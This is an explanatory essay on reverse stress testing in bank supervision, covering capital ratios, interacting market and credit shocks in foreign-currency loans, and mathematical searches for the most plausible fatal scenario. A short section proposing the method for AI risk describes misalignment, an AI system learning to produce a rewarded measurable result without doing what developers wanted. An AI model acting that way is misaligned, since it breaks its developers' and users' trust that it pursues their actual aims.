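# Reverse stress testing and combined scenarios in bank supervision as a model for AI risk

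## What is a reverse stress test, and why do supervisors ask for one?

A stress test estimates what a stated adverse scenario, such as a deep recession, would do to an institution or a whole system. Both banks and the public authorities that supervise them run stress tests. In a reverse stress test, the bank first specifies a failure and then looks for scenarios that would produce it. Supervisors began asking for reverse tests after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and in 2026 the European Central Bank had 110 banks run one.

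Little in the procedure is specific to banking. It needs a definition of failure and some idea of which conditions make failure more likely, and at least rough versions of both exist for artificial intelligence (AI). The dangers include AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, people who use AI to do harm, and wars or rivalries that make either of these worse. A reverse stress test for AI would start from a catastrophe and work back to the combination of dangers that could cause it.

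### Capital, losses and the CET1 ratio

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and investors. Its capital, the shareholders' stake, is the value of its assets minus what it owes, not a reserve of cash. Capital shrinks when the assets lose value, because the bank still owes as much as before. If losses use up all of its capital, the bank is insolvent.

Some loans go bad every year, and banks set aside money, called provisions, to cover them. *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer from the Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, describes provisions as covering the losses a bank expects and capital as covering any losses beyond them. A bank with more than enough capital can still fail from illiquidity, which occurs when depositors and lenders withdraw their money faster than the bank can sell its assets.

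Banks need more capital when their assets are riskier, so regulators weight assets by risk. A loan to a company counts for more than the same sum in a safe government bond, and the weighted total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors express changes in this ratio in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall of 300 basis points is 3 percentage points.

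A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of assets and owes €94 billion, so it has €6 billion of capital, all of it Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality kind. Its risk-weighted assets are €50 billion, so its CET1 ratio is 6 divided by 50, or 12%.

### The test forwards and backwards

In an ordinary stress test the bank, or its supervisor, begins with a scenario. Say that over two years unemployment rises by 4 percentage points and house prices fall by 20%. Unemployment and house prices are risk factors, meaning quantities or conditions that a scenario changes. The next step turns the scenario into losses. Suppose the invented bank's records suggest that each extra point of unemployment costs it €0.25 billion, and each 10% off house prices another €0.25 billion, after counting the income it would still earn. The scenario then costs €1.5 billion. Last comes the remaining capital:

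CET1 ratio after the stress = (6 − 1.5) / 50 = 9%

Whether the bank's loss of 300 basis points is acceptable depends on the capital hurdle rate, a threshold set beforehand. The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors from the major economies agree common standards, allows the hurdle to be at or above the regulatory minimum in its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026). If the hurdle here is 7%, the bank passes.

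The US Federal Reserve ran the first substantial supervisory test of this kind in early 2009, on the country's 19 largest banks. By the Toronto Centre's account, the banks had to project their losses over two years under a baseline scenario and a more adverse one, using set figures for economic growth, unemployment and house prices. Supervisors then reviewed the submissions, corrected optimistic assumptions and ran their own models. Under the adverse scenario, 10 of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in total. The exercise helped to calm the markets, partly because the US Treasury stood ready to supply the money. But the adverse scenario was not remote, since its designers estimated a roughly 10 to 15% chance that each economic variable would turn out worse. A bank that passed therefore learned that it could survive one particular recession, but very little about what would make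 it fail.

For that, the bank has to work through the steps in reverse. It starts from the outcome that counts as failure, here the same 7% threshold. At 7%, the invented bank has €3.5 billion of capital left, so it must have lost €2.5 billion. It then looks for scenarios that would cause that loss. Unemployment could rise 6 points while house prices fall 40%, or rise 8 points while house prices fall 20%. A 6-point rise and a 20% fall would also be enough if a fraud cost the bank another €0.5 billion.

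The forward test gave a single ratio, 9%, but the backward test gives many scenarios, and the bank has to decide which of them deserve attention. Economists have formal methods for finding the most plausible one. The invented figures also make the method look better than it is, because they assume that the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, which is often untrue in a real crisis.

Sensitivity analysis and scenario analysis, two terms used alongside reverse stress testing, are easily confused. In a sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one or more inputs and measures the effect, without a story about why they changed. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) gives the example of equity prices falling by 10%, 20% and 30%, or interest rates rising by 100, 200 and 300 basis points. A scenario analysis includes such a story. In the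 *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (2012), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, a scenario usually has a coherent narrative that explains why certain events happen together and in what order. A sensitivity analysis can also include several shocks at once, such as higher default rates and lower collateral values, so the number of shocks does not distinguish the two. A combined scenario is one in which several shocks occur together.

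Unlike both, reverse stress testing starts with damage to the bank and works back to scenarios that could cause it. A bank may use sensitivities along the way to find out which shocks hurt it most.

### Where supervisors draw the line

A reverse stress test depends on its failure threshold, which supervisors do not all set in the same place. Under the Basel Committee's current definition, a bank starts from a "pre-defined adverse outcome", such as a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency or illiquidity. An accountant could confirm most of these outcomes. The definition belongs to a line of guidance that includes the Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018), which replaced the 2009 text.

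In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, makes reverse stress tests compulsory for firms in scope. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a chapter of its rulebook, a firm must test its business plan to failure. The accompanying guidance, the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015), defines failure as the point where the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business. For example, its trading partners may refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders may refuse to put in new capital. The PRA adds that this can happen well before the firm's financial resources run out.

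The European Union's version lies between the two. The European Banking Authority (EBA) still lists its 2018 *Guidelines on stress testing* as applicable. They also start from a pre-defined outcome. Their examples are the point at which the business model becomes unviable and the point at which the authorities can treat the bank as "failing or likely to fail", the trigger in EU law for taking over a collapsing bank.

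This could matter for the invented bank. With a capital ratio of 9%, it has breached no minimum and owes less than it owns, so on the Basel examples it has not failed, provided it can pay its bills. But if its lenders respond to the fall from 12% by not renewing their loans, it has failed in the PRA's sense. The PRA's threshold is probably closer to how banks fail in practice, but it is harder to search for because the scenario has to include what other people believe about the bank. The PRA may therefore ask a firm to quantify the level of financial resources at which the firm thinks it would fail.

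Supervisors also disagree about the role of likelihood. The PRA's rule requires a firm to assess the likelihood of the circumstances that would make it fail, and to act if the risk exceeds what it is prepared to tolerate. The three US agencies saw an advantage in reverse testing because it lets a bank set aside estimates of likelihood and concentrate on what could destroy it.

The US position has some merit. In 2009 the Basel Committee concluded from the crisis that estimating the probability of stress events in advance is problematic, because the statistical relationships behind the estimates tend to break down under stress. But any bank will fail if the shocks are large enough, and a list of everything that could ruin it is not much use to its board. The US agencies seem to have recognised this, since they also told banks to begin with the scenarios that would do the most damage and those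 that "seem most imminent", which requires a judgement of likelihood. Banks therefore eventually need some measure of plausibility, meaning how likely a scenario is or how easily it could be reached. The agencies' practical advice is to find what would break the bank before asking whether it could happen, so that nobody rules out a scenario too early.

### Why the requirement came after 2008

Before the crisis, banks ruled out scenarios too early. The Basel Committee's 2009 review found that the scenarios banks had labelled "severe" typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings. A test with losses that small shows almost nothing about what would make a bank fail. Risk managers who wanted harsher scenarios often could not get senior management to back them, and boards tended to dismiss extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible.

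Banks that built their scenarios from past crises had a different problem. The securities at the centre of the trouble were backed by bundles of mortgages and other loans, and they were too new to have been through a crisis. Many banks also tested each type of risk in a separate unit. The Committee noted that retail lenders at some banks were already cutting their exposure to US subprime mortgages, the loans made to the least creditworthy borrowers, while traders at the same banks stayed optimistic about securities backed by those loans. A test of the whole firm would have brought the two groups together.

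The call for reverse tests came partly from the industry. In August 2008, a few weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a financial industry group on counterparty risk recommended that firms explore which events could significantly harm them. The following year the Basel Committee made it one of its principles that banks should determine which scenarios could threaten their viability and so "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks".

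The Committee gave the example of a bank with large holdings of complex credit products. The bank could have asked what would cause losses on the scale that the crisis later brought, then checked whether its hedges would still offset those losses if nobody was buying and the firms on the other side of the contracts were in trouble. Some banks had bought protection from specialist insurers whose finances deteriorated at the same time as the assets they insured. A bank that looked at the assets and the insurers separately would miss this risk.

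The Committee made this claim in hindsight and did not show that any bank had avoided the crisis by running a reverse stress test. It did report that most senior managers saw little value in the exercise before the crisis because the event seemed so remote, and that some banks had since used it successfully to find concentrations of risk.

When the US agencies consulted on their guidance in 2011, three respondents doubted that reverse stress tests were effective, because the scenarios were unlikely and extreme and the results might be of questionable value. Another feared that a bad result would lead directly to a demand for more capital. The agencies replied to this last concern that a result need not lead to immediate action and that some results are useful mainly as information.

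Supervisors argued that a reverse stress test helps a bank see the joint effect of several extreme events that might threaten its survival "even if in isolation each of the effects might be manageable". In their example, unemployment rises enough to cause heavy credit losses, a market disturbance adds further losses and raises the cost of funding, and a fraud inside the firm damages its finances and reputation. This is a fatal combination, meaning a set of conditions that together cross the failure threshold. A bank that tested each of these events separately could pass every test and still fail if they happened together.

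### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

The reasoning in that example does not depend on money, and a rough parallel exists in the risks from AI.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. It does not require malice. Developers train a system by rewarding some measurable result, and the system may learn to produce that result without doing what they wanted. The harm depends heavily on what the system can access. The same unintended aim matters much less in a system confined to a sealed test environment than in one that runs a company's servers.

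Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. A group might use one to plan an attack on a power grid or to get past a technical obstacle in making a biological weapon. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it, and the user is the one who intends harm. An important risk factor is the security of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

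Conflict is war, crisis or hostile rivalry between states or other powerful groups. It predates AI and can be catastrophic without it. It belongs on the list because rivals under pressure may shorten safety testing to keep up, hand military decisions to systems they do not fully understand, or keep quiet about an accident that others needed to know about.

Misalignment, misuse and conflict may each be survivable alone. Engineers can shut down a misaligned system, police and health services can contain an attack, and diplomats have defused many crises. But these remedies depend on one another. A government that relies on an AI system in the middle of a war will find it much harder to shut that system down, and investigators who cannot tell a misaligned system from an enemy's sabotage may respond to the wrong problem. Banks had a comparable problem in 2008, and their supervisors responded,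 in part, by having them reason backwards from failure. Can the same backward search, starting from a stated catastrophe, find which combinations of the three risks matter most?

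## Why test shocks together rather than one at a time?

The invented bank lost €0.25 billion for each extra point of unemployment, regardless of house prices. Real mortgage losses, however, depend on how many borrowers default multiplied by how much of each defaulted loan the bank fails to recover.

Suppose the bank has €50 billion of mortgages. In a normal year 2% of them default and the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan, or €0.2 billion in total. If unemployment pushes defaults up to 6%, the loss rises to €0.6 billion. If house prices fall instead, so that the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the loss rises to €0.5 billion. Tested separately, the two shocks add €0.4 billion and €0.3 billion, or €0.7 billion in total. If they happen together, 6% of the loans default and the bank loses half of each, for a loss of €1.5 billion, which is €1.3 billion more than in a normal year.

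This is a superadditive interaction, meaning that the shocks cause more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Interaction differs from correlation, which describes how often shocks occur together, so even unrelated shocks can interact.

### A loan in foreign money

Testing shocks separately gives a bank at least some warning about its mortgages, because each shock does some damage alone, but it may give no warning about a foreign-currency loan.

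A borrower earns 100 a year in home currency and owes foreign-currency payments worth 60 a year. If the home currency loses 30% of its value, the payments rise to 60 / 0.7, or 85.7, which the borrower can still cover. If income instead falls by 30% to 70 and the exchange rate doesn't change, the borrower can still pay the 60. But if both happen, the borrower owes 85.7 on an income of 70, falls 15.7 short and defaults.

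The borrower began with a cushion of 40, the gap between income and payment. The fall in the currency uses up 25.7 of it and the fall in income uses up 30. The borrower can absorb either shock alone, but together they use up 55.7, which is 15.7 more than the cushion. Testing the shocks separately misses this shortfall because each test starts with the full cushion.

If the currency loses a share x of its value and income falls by a share y, the borrower defaults when

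(1 − x) × (1 − y) < 0.6

Either shock alone has to exceed 40% to cause a default. When both happen, falls of about 23% each are enough.

In the years before the financial crisis, many households in Austria and in Central and Eastern Europe took out mortgages in foreign currencies because the interest rates were lower. Lenders borrowed the same foreign currency that they lent, so they seemed to have passed the exchange-rate risk on to their customers. A fall in the home currency even appeared to help them, since it made the loans worth more in home money. *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (Hartmann, Kwast and Praet, 2009) points out that a risk manager could conclude from this that a recession and a fall in the currency tend to offset each other. That conclusion is mistaken because the fall in the currency also makes it harder for borrowers to repay.

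### Why adding up was supposed to be safe

Banks and their regulators divide risk into types. Market risk is the risk of loss when prices such as exchange rates or interest rates move, and credit risk is the risk that borrowers do not repay. Under Basel II, an earlier set of international capital rules, a bank calculated the capital it needed for market risk and credit risk separately and added the two figures.

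Most people in the industry thought this was cautious, because the worst year for exchange rates is unlikely to be the worst year for defaults, and a bank with enough capital for both at once would hold more than it needed. Banks argued that regulators should let them hold less. Estimates of the possible saving ranged from 10 to 30%, according to the Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* (2011), a survey by a working group of supervisors.

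Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, showed that the argument assumes, often falsely, that a bank can be divided into two portfolios, one exposed only to market risk and the other only to credit risk. If it can, the losses add up exactly, and the sum of the two capital figures is at least as high as the bank needs. But a foreign-currency loan cannot go into either portfolio, because its value depends on both the exchange rate and the borrower's income.

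Their test for interaction is a subtraction. Take the change in the portfolio's value when both shocks happen, then subtract the changes when each happens alone. For the borrower above, counting the shortfall as the bank's loss:

interaction = −15.7 − (0 + 0) = −15.7

A negative answer means that the shocks do more damage together, which Breuer and colleagues call malign interaction. They proved that if the answer is never negative, adding up the separate risks never understates the total under any "subadditive" measure of risk, one that never rates a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts. If the answer is negative in even one scenario, adding up gives too low a figure under at least one reasonable measure of risk.

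This second result is weaker than it sounds because the measure used in the proof depends only on the one bad scenario. A bank that averages over many scenarios might still find that adding up is cautious enough. We would need data to know whether the problem is large in practice.

### How large the gap was

Breuer and colleagues therefore simulated a portfolio of 100 one-year loans of €10,000 each, taken out in Swiss francs by borrowers whose income is in euros. Each borrower could initially repay 1.2 times the loan. In one version the borrowers were rated BBB+, with a 0.1% chance of default in the year, and in another they were rated B+, with a 2% chance. The researchers fitted a statistical model of growth, interest rates and exchange rates to data for Austria, Switzerland and their main trading partners, then used it to simulate 100,000 possible years.

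They measured risk by expected shortfall, which is the average result in the worst 10%, 5%, 1% (and so on) of those years. The required capital is the gap between that average and the bank's normal profit. They calculated this capital for exchange and interest rates alone, for borrowers' personal misfortunes alone, and for everything together. The table gives the joint figure divided by the sum of the separate ones. A ratio of 2 means the bank needs twice as much capital as the sum of the separate figures.

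| Worst share of years | Franc loans, BBB+ | Franc loans, B+ | Euro loans, BBB+ | Euro loans, B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| 1% | 1.94 | 3.54 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| 0.5% | 2.73 | 4.48 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| 0.1% | 8.22 | 7.59 | 1.31 | 1.25 |

Every ratio is above 1. For the franc loans, the gap widens as the years get worse, so adding up the separate results is least reliable in the years that a stress test is meant to cover. The euro loans show a smaller effect, which comes from interest rates. When rates rise, borrowers owe more, and a larger share of them default.

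The losses compound mainly because a fall in the euro raises every borrower's payment in the same year, using up the cushion that would have protected them against losing a job or some income. Very little of the compounding comes from the shocks tending to occur together, since the correlation between economic growth and the exchange rate in the fitted model was only −0.04.

The ratio depended heavily on the size of the cushion. For B+ borrowers in the worst 1% of years, it was 19.5 when they could repay 1.1 times the loan, 3.54 at 1.2 times and 1.83 at 1.3 times. Borrowers with a thin cushion can earn a B+ rating only if their incomes are very steady, so a test of credit risk alone shows almost no problem with them.

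The ratio of 8.22 rests on a handful of extreme draws, and its standard error is about a fifth of the estimate. The portfolio is hypothetical, with every loan starting and ending on the same day. The ratios are also large partly because the separate figures are small. For the B+ loans in the worst 1% of years, market risk needed €1,641 of capital and credit risk €1,523, while the two modelled jointly needed €11,201, on loans of €1 million. A flat 8% capital requirement, which the researchers assumed when they set the interest rates on the loans, would be €80,000. So the simulation is good evidence that adding up separately modelled risks can badly understate the capital needed, but much weaker evidence that a bank holding the standard minimum would have failed.

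The result fed into the Basel Committee's working paper *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009). The project behind the paper began in 2006, before the crisis, and involved 25 researchers from 18 public authorities. By the time the paper appeared, the crisis had provided a larger example. The paper's summary describes how market and credit risk can reinforce each other, and how losses grow when assets become hard to sell. Hartmann and colleagues, who summarised the project, gave adjustable-rate mortgages, including subprime ones, as another case where the losses compound. The lender passes the risk of rising interest rates to borrowers, but can then lose money when borrowers default on the higher payments.

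### When adding up overstates the risk

Shocks can also cancel out. If the borrower's income halves to 50, it falls 10 short of the payment of 60. But if the home currency also rises by a third, the payment falls to 45 and the borrower can meet it. A bank that tested each shock separately and added the losses would expect to lose 10, when the combined loss is zero.

Some harms overlap. If either of two shocks would make a borrower default on the whole loan, a bank that adds up the losses from each shock counts that loan twice.

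The most careful example of adding up separate risks being cautious comes from Alessandri and Drehmann (2010), in *An economic capital model integrating credit and interest rate risk*. They modelled a bank with a typical British mix of company loans, mortgages and credit cards, and found that it needed less capital for defaults and interest rates together than the sum of what it needed for each separately. This was true even though rising interest rates hurt the bank in two ways, since more borrowers default and the bank's own borrowing costs go up before it can raise what it charges. But many defaults have personal causes that have little to do with the economy, and the bank can raise its lending rates after a while, so borrowers pay for part of the extra risk.

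Alessandri and Drehmann still advised banks to assume that additive rules are unreliable. Their model left out securitisation, derivatives and the risk of running short of cash, all of which were central to the crisis. It also assumed that the bank always recovers the same fraction of a defaulted loan, so it missed how falling house prices multiply the losses from defaults.

*Does adding up of economic capital ... amount to conservative risk assessment?* (2010), the journal version of the work on franc loans, also allows that adding separate risk estimates can overstate or understate the combined risk. The direction of the error depends mainly on whether the same asset is exposed to both shocks and whether one shock uses up the protection against the other.

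Most of the studies that had found large savings from diversification used a method that could only find savings. They started with separate totals for market and credit risk and estimated how often both would be bad at once, which assumes that the bank divides neatly into two parts. The Basel Committee's working group made this criticism in 2011, and noted that studies of whole banks tend to find savings while studies of particular portfolios often find that the risks compound each other. Martin Summer, a member of the group, had co-written the research on franc loans, so the group's survey is not fully independent support for that research.

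A bank could in principle fix the problem by modelling all its risks jointly. Hartmann and colleagues warned that this is expensive and awkward, partly because banks measure market risk over days or weeks and credit risk over about a year. Breuer and colleagues suggested a cheaper fix. A bank that tests exchange rates alone normally assumes that no borrower defaults. If regulators made it assume instead that borrowers have little money to spare, the test would produce defaults, and adding up the separate results would again give a cautious estimate of total risk.

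### How supervisors build a combined scenario

A stress test can deal with interaction more directly by including several shocks in one scenario. Supervisors mostly write these scenarios by hand, starting with a story about what goes wrong. The Federal Reserve's "severely adverse" scenario for 2026 is a severe global recession with a collapse in property prices. US unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by almost 40%. The Fed sets a quarterly path for each variable and tests whether banks can withstand nine quarters of the scenario.

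The 10% peak comes from the scenario design policy that the Fed first issued in 2013. Under that policy, unemployment in this scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, in line with past severe recessions. If that would leave it below 10%, the Fed generally raises the peak to at least 10%, which was about the average peak in the three most recent severe recessions when it wrote the policy. Unemployment was about 4.5% at the start of the 2026 scenario, so a 5-point rise would have reached only about 9.5%, and the floor applied. The floor makes the shock larger when the economy is healthy, which is when banks can most easily build up capital.

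In 2019 the Fed added a rule for house prices in its stress tests. The ratio of house prices to disposable income must fall by at least 25%, or further if needed to reach its low point after the 2007–2009 crisis.

The other variables then have to be consistent with the scenario. For example, share prices should not boom while unemployment doubles. The designers rely on judgement and on how the variables have moved together before, but those relationships change in a crisis. Most correlations rise, and the Basel Committee's working group gave 1987, 1998 and 2008 as times when they came close to 1. To deal with this, the economist Paul Kupiec proposed in 1998 to fix the large shock first and then set every other variable to its expected value given that shock. He tested the method on currency portfolios during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, and losses rarely exceeded its predictions.

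Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden jump in market prices, and some must assume the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most. The Fed calculates these losses separately and adds them to the losses from the recession. So even a test designed to combine shocks relies partly on the simple addition that the research on franc loans called into question, and the total could be too high or too low for a particular bank.

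### One scenario among very many

A combined scenario captures an interaction only if the model that turns the scenario into losses includes that interaction. The 2026 scenario would show the compounding in the mortgage example above if the Fed's models let defaults and recovery rates worsen together, but not if they held recovery rates fixed.

The scenario is also only one of a huge number. If each of just ten variables can rise, fall or stay where it is, there are 59,049 combinations, before anyone decides how far each variable moves or in which quarter. Some of these are absurd, but many are plausible, and a single scenario excludes even obvious alternatives. For instance, the Fed's usual recession scenario has interest rates falling, so it did not cover the rapid rise in rates under way in 2023.

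Running more scenarios helps. Since 2024 the Federal Reserve has also run exploratory scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, and banks write their own. When the Fed, FDIC and OCC consulted on their stress-testing guidance, some respondents wanted common models so that supervisors could compare banks, and others asked how many tests a bank should run. The agencies declined to prescribe common models or a number of tests, because a standard test might not cover a particular bank's risks, so each bank must decide which combinations are worth testing.

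Whoever chooses which shocks to combine must already suspect the dangerous combination. An Austrian lender that believed a weaker euro would offset the effects of a recession would have paired the recession with a stronger euro as its worst case. Payments on franc loans would have become cheaper in euros, most borrowers would have kept paying, and the bank would have passed the test. A systematic search would not depend on the scenario author's hunch, but it would still need a model in which the exchange rate affects whether people can repay.

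## How is the most plausible fatal combination found mathematically?

A supervisor can make the Austrian lender's mistake and pair the wrong shocks. *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction* (Pritsker, 2017) gives an example in which a supervisor's scenario has asset 1 falling by 5% and asset 2 falling by 10%. A bank owns $2 billion of asset 1 and has a $1 billion short position in asset 2, meaning a bet that gains when the price falls. The bank loses $100 million on asset 1 and gains $100 million on asset 2, so it passes the test with no loss. If asset 2 had risen by 10%, the bank would have lost $200 million. A bank that could predict the scenario might build such a position on purpose, and Pritsker cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's scenarios have been predictable from year to year. A mathematical search avoids this mistake by working from the bank's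 actual positions.

### The parts of the search

The search needs a vector of risk factors, x = (x1, x2, …), which is a list of numbers such as the rise in unemployment and the fall in house prices. Each set of values is one scenario. A loss function L(x) gives the loss in each scenario, and the failure threshold c is the loss at which the bank fails. For the invented bank, L(x) added up the losses from unemployment and house prices, and c was €2.5 billion. Many scenarios cross the threshold, so the search also needs a measure of plausibility to rank them.

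Researchers have set the problem up in two ways that mirror each other:

- Worst case: among the scenarios that are plausible enough, find the one with the largest loss L(x).
- Most likely breach: among the scenarios with L(x) ≥ c, find the most plausible one.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, looked for the worst case by using the distribution of the risk factors to define a plausible region, then searching that region for the largest loss. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, looked for the most likely breach. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) did the same in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, where the failure is a fall in the bank's CET1 ratio. Only the search for the most likely breach is strictly a reverse stress test, because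 it starts from the failure. Hurlin and colleagues call its result the "design point", a structural engineering term for the most probable way a structure can fail.

### Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure of plausibility is Mahalanobis distance. It is the distance between a scenario and the expected outcome, counted in standard deviations (the typical size of a factor's movements) and adjusted for how the factors usually move together. In symbols:

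d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here μ is the list of expected values and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how closely each pair moves together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

The formula is simpler for two standardised factors, which have an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is ρ, then

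d² = (x1² − 2ρ·x1·x2 + x2²) / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, a scenario in which both factors rise by 1 has a distance of 1.15. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the distance is 2, because factors that normally move together have moved apart. With no correlation, the formula reduces to Pythagoras' theorem and both scenarios have a distance of 1.41.

If the factors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of a scenario is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is its Mahalanobis distance from the expected outcome. Likelihood falls as d grows, so the most plausible breach is the one closest to the expected outcome.

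### Two correlated factors

In a simple example, two standardised factors have a correlation of 0.5, the loss is L = 3x1 + x2, and the failure threshold is c = 6.5. On a graph of x1 against x2, the breaches are the points on or beyond the line 3x1 + x2 = 6.5. Equally plausible scenarios form ellipses around the centre, and the most plausible breach is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the line.

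Glasserman and colleagues give a formula for this point, which applies when the factors are normal and the loss is a weighted sum. If a = (3, 1) is the list of weights and the expected values are zero,

x* = c × Σa / (aᵀΣa)

Σa is the covariance of each factor with the loss. For factor 1 it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and for factor 2 it is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. The denominator is the variance of the loss, 3 × 3.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 13. Since 6.5 / 13 = 0.5, the most plausible fatal combination is half of (3.5, 2.5), or (1.75, 1.25). Its distance is 6.5 / √13 = 1.80.

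Factor 2 does only a third as much damage per standard deviation as factor 1, but it moves more than two-thirds as far in the most plausible fatal combination because it tends to rise when factor 1 rises.

| Scenario that reaches a loss of 6.5 | x1 | x2 | Distance | Likelihood relative to the most plausible breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible breach | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 1 |
| x2 takes its expected value given x1 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.91 |
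| x1 moves alone | 2.17 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.22 |

A simple sensitivity analysis would move x1 alone, and the shock needed to cause a breach that way is less than a quarter as likely as the most plausible breach. A bank that relied on this analysis would overestimate its safety.

Kupiec's method of fixing one shock and setting everything else to its expected value does much better. Breuer and colleagues showed in 2009 that this gives the most plausible scenario of all the approaches in the literature for filling in the other factors. It falls a little short here because it puts the whole initial shock on factor 1, while the full search can shift some of the movement to factor 2.

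### From distance to probability

For a weighted sum of normal factors, the distance also gives the chance of failure. Here that chance is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.80, about 3.6%.

Hurlin and colleagues score each scenario differently, by the chance of a joint shock at least as far from the centre in any direction. With two factors and a distance of 1.80, the score is 20%. This is much higher than the 3.6% chance of failure because it includes shocks in harmless directions, even those that would make the bank money. The score also depends on the number of factors. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the bank would raise it to 97%, while the chance of failure would stay at 3.6%. The score can rank scenarios within one model, but a board could easily misread it as the probability of failure.

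The same problem can distort the worst-case search. With two factors, an ellipse that contains 95% of the probability has a radius of 2.45, and the worst loss inside it is 8.8. Adding eight irrelevant factors raises the radius to 4.28 and the worst loss to 15.4, although the bank is no riskier. Breuer and colleagues treated this dependence on the number of factors as an open problem and proposed a measure of plausibility that avoids it. If the analyst fixes the distance at 2 instead of fixing the probability, the worst loss is 7.2 however many irrelevant factors there are.

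Even with two factors, the 95% ellipse is too cautious for a bank that only wants to survive 95% of the time. The loss stays below 5.9 with that probability, so a bank with enough capital for a loss of 8.8 would hold about 50% more than it needed. Pritsker criticizes worst-case methods in general for meeting the safety target with, often, far more capital than it requires.

### Adding an interaction

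The losses so far have been weighted sums, and the last section showed why real losses often are not. Suppose that two independent factors cause a loss of

L = x1 + x2 + x1·x2

and that the failure threshold is 8. If either factor moves alone, the product term is zero and the factor has to move 8 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. If both move together, 2 standard deviations each are enough, since 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. This is the most plausible breach, at a distance of 2.83.

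Without the product term, both factors would have to move by 4, at a distance of 5.66, and the chance of a loss of 8 would be less than one in 100 million. With the product term, the chance is more than one in 2,000, because both factors move by at least 2 about that often. A bank whose model only added the losses would conclude that a loss of 8 was almost impossible, even if it tested both factors together.

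The product term can also mislead the search. If both factors move by −4, meaning that conditions improve a great deal, the formula gives −4 − 4 + 16 = 8, which is a false breach that arises only because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A computer that started its search on that side of the graph could settle on this false breach, since every other breach nearby is less plausible.

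Hurlin and colleagues address both parts of this difficulty. They allow limits on each factor and can rule out scenarios in which borrowers' credit improves under stress. They also run the search from many starting points and keep the closest breach. Neither precaution guarantees finding the true optimum when the loss function is complicated and has many factors.

### More than one answer

Suppose a bank fails if a housing crash reaches 3 standard deviations or a cyberattack reaches 3.1, and the two are unrelated. The most plausible cause of failure is the housing crash. A board that saw only this answer would not learn about the cyberattack, which is 74% as likely.

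Glasserman and colleagues warn that even the most likely scenario can mislead when it stands alone. Hurlin and colleagues therefore also collect the near-optimal breaches, defined as those with

d² ≤ d*² + ε

where d* is the distance of the most plausible breach and ε is a tolerance. With ε = 1, every scenario in the set is at least 61% as likely as the best one.

In the example with the threshold of 6.5, the near-optimal scenarios that lose exactly 6.5 run from (1.51, 1.97) to (1.99, 0.53). Factor 1 varies by only about a third along this range, while factor 2 varies almost fourfold. The single most plausible scenario doesn't show this difference. A bank that wanted to prevent this failure should therefore watch factor 1 and not attach much meaning to the exact figure of 1.25 for factor 2.

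A near-optimal set usually contains infinitely many scenarios, and a board can discuss only a few, so Hurlin and colleagues propose a shortlist of 5 to 12. They would run the search from many starting points and keep each distinct solution. They would also fix geopolitical stress at several levels and, for each level, find the most plausible economic shocks that would combine with it to cause a breach. They would then sample more scenarios around all of these. The shortlist would begin with the most plausible breach, and they would repeatedly add the candidate furthest from those already on it.

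Flood and Korenko (2015), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, instead search a sparse grid of well-spread points from a joint distribution. Archer and Selmi, in *Extremely (un)likely*, derive scenarios that are equally likely and equally harmful. Hurlin and colleagues' list seems the most useful to a board because it starts with the failure and keeps only scenarios that cause it, although they leave a full application to real data for later work.

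### When the loss has no formula

A large bank may have to revalue thousands of contracts to calculate its loss in a scenario, so it has no short formula for L(x). It can still simulate many scenarios, calculate the loss in each and look at what the worst ones have in common.

In *Reverse Stress Testing*, Albanese, Crépey and Iabichino (2020) did this for a portfolio of 100,000 derivative trades with about 2,500 trading partners. They simulated 20,000 paths for interest rates, exchange rates and defaults over 50 years. For each path, they calculated how much it added to the return shareholders would require on their capital at risk. They set aside the 20 most extreme paths, kept the next 180 and recorded the state of the economy when each path used up the most capital. The main calculation took about three hours on one server.

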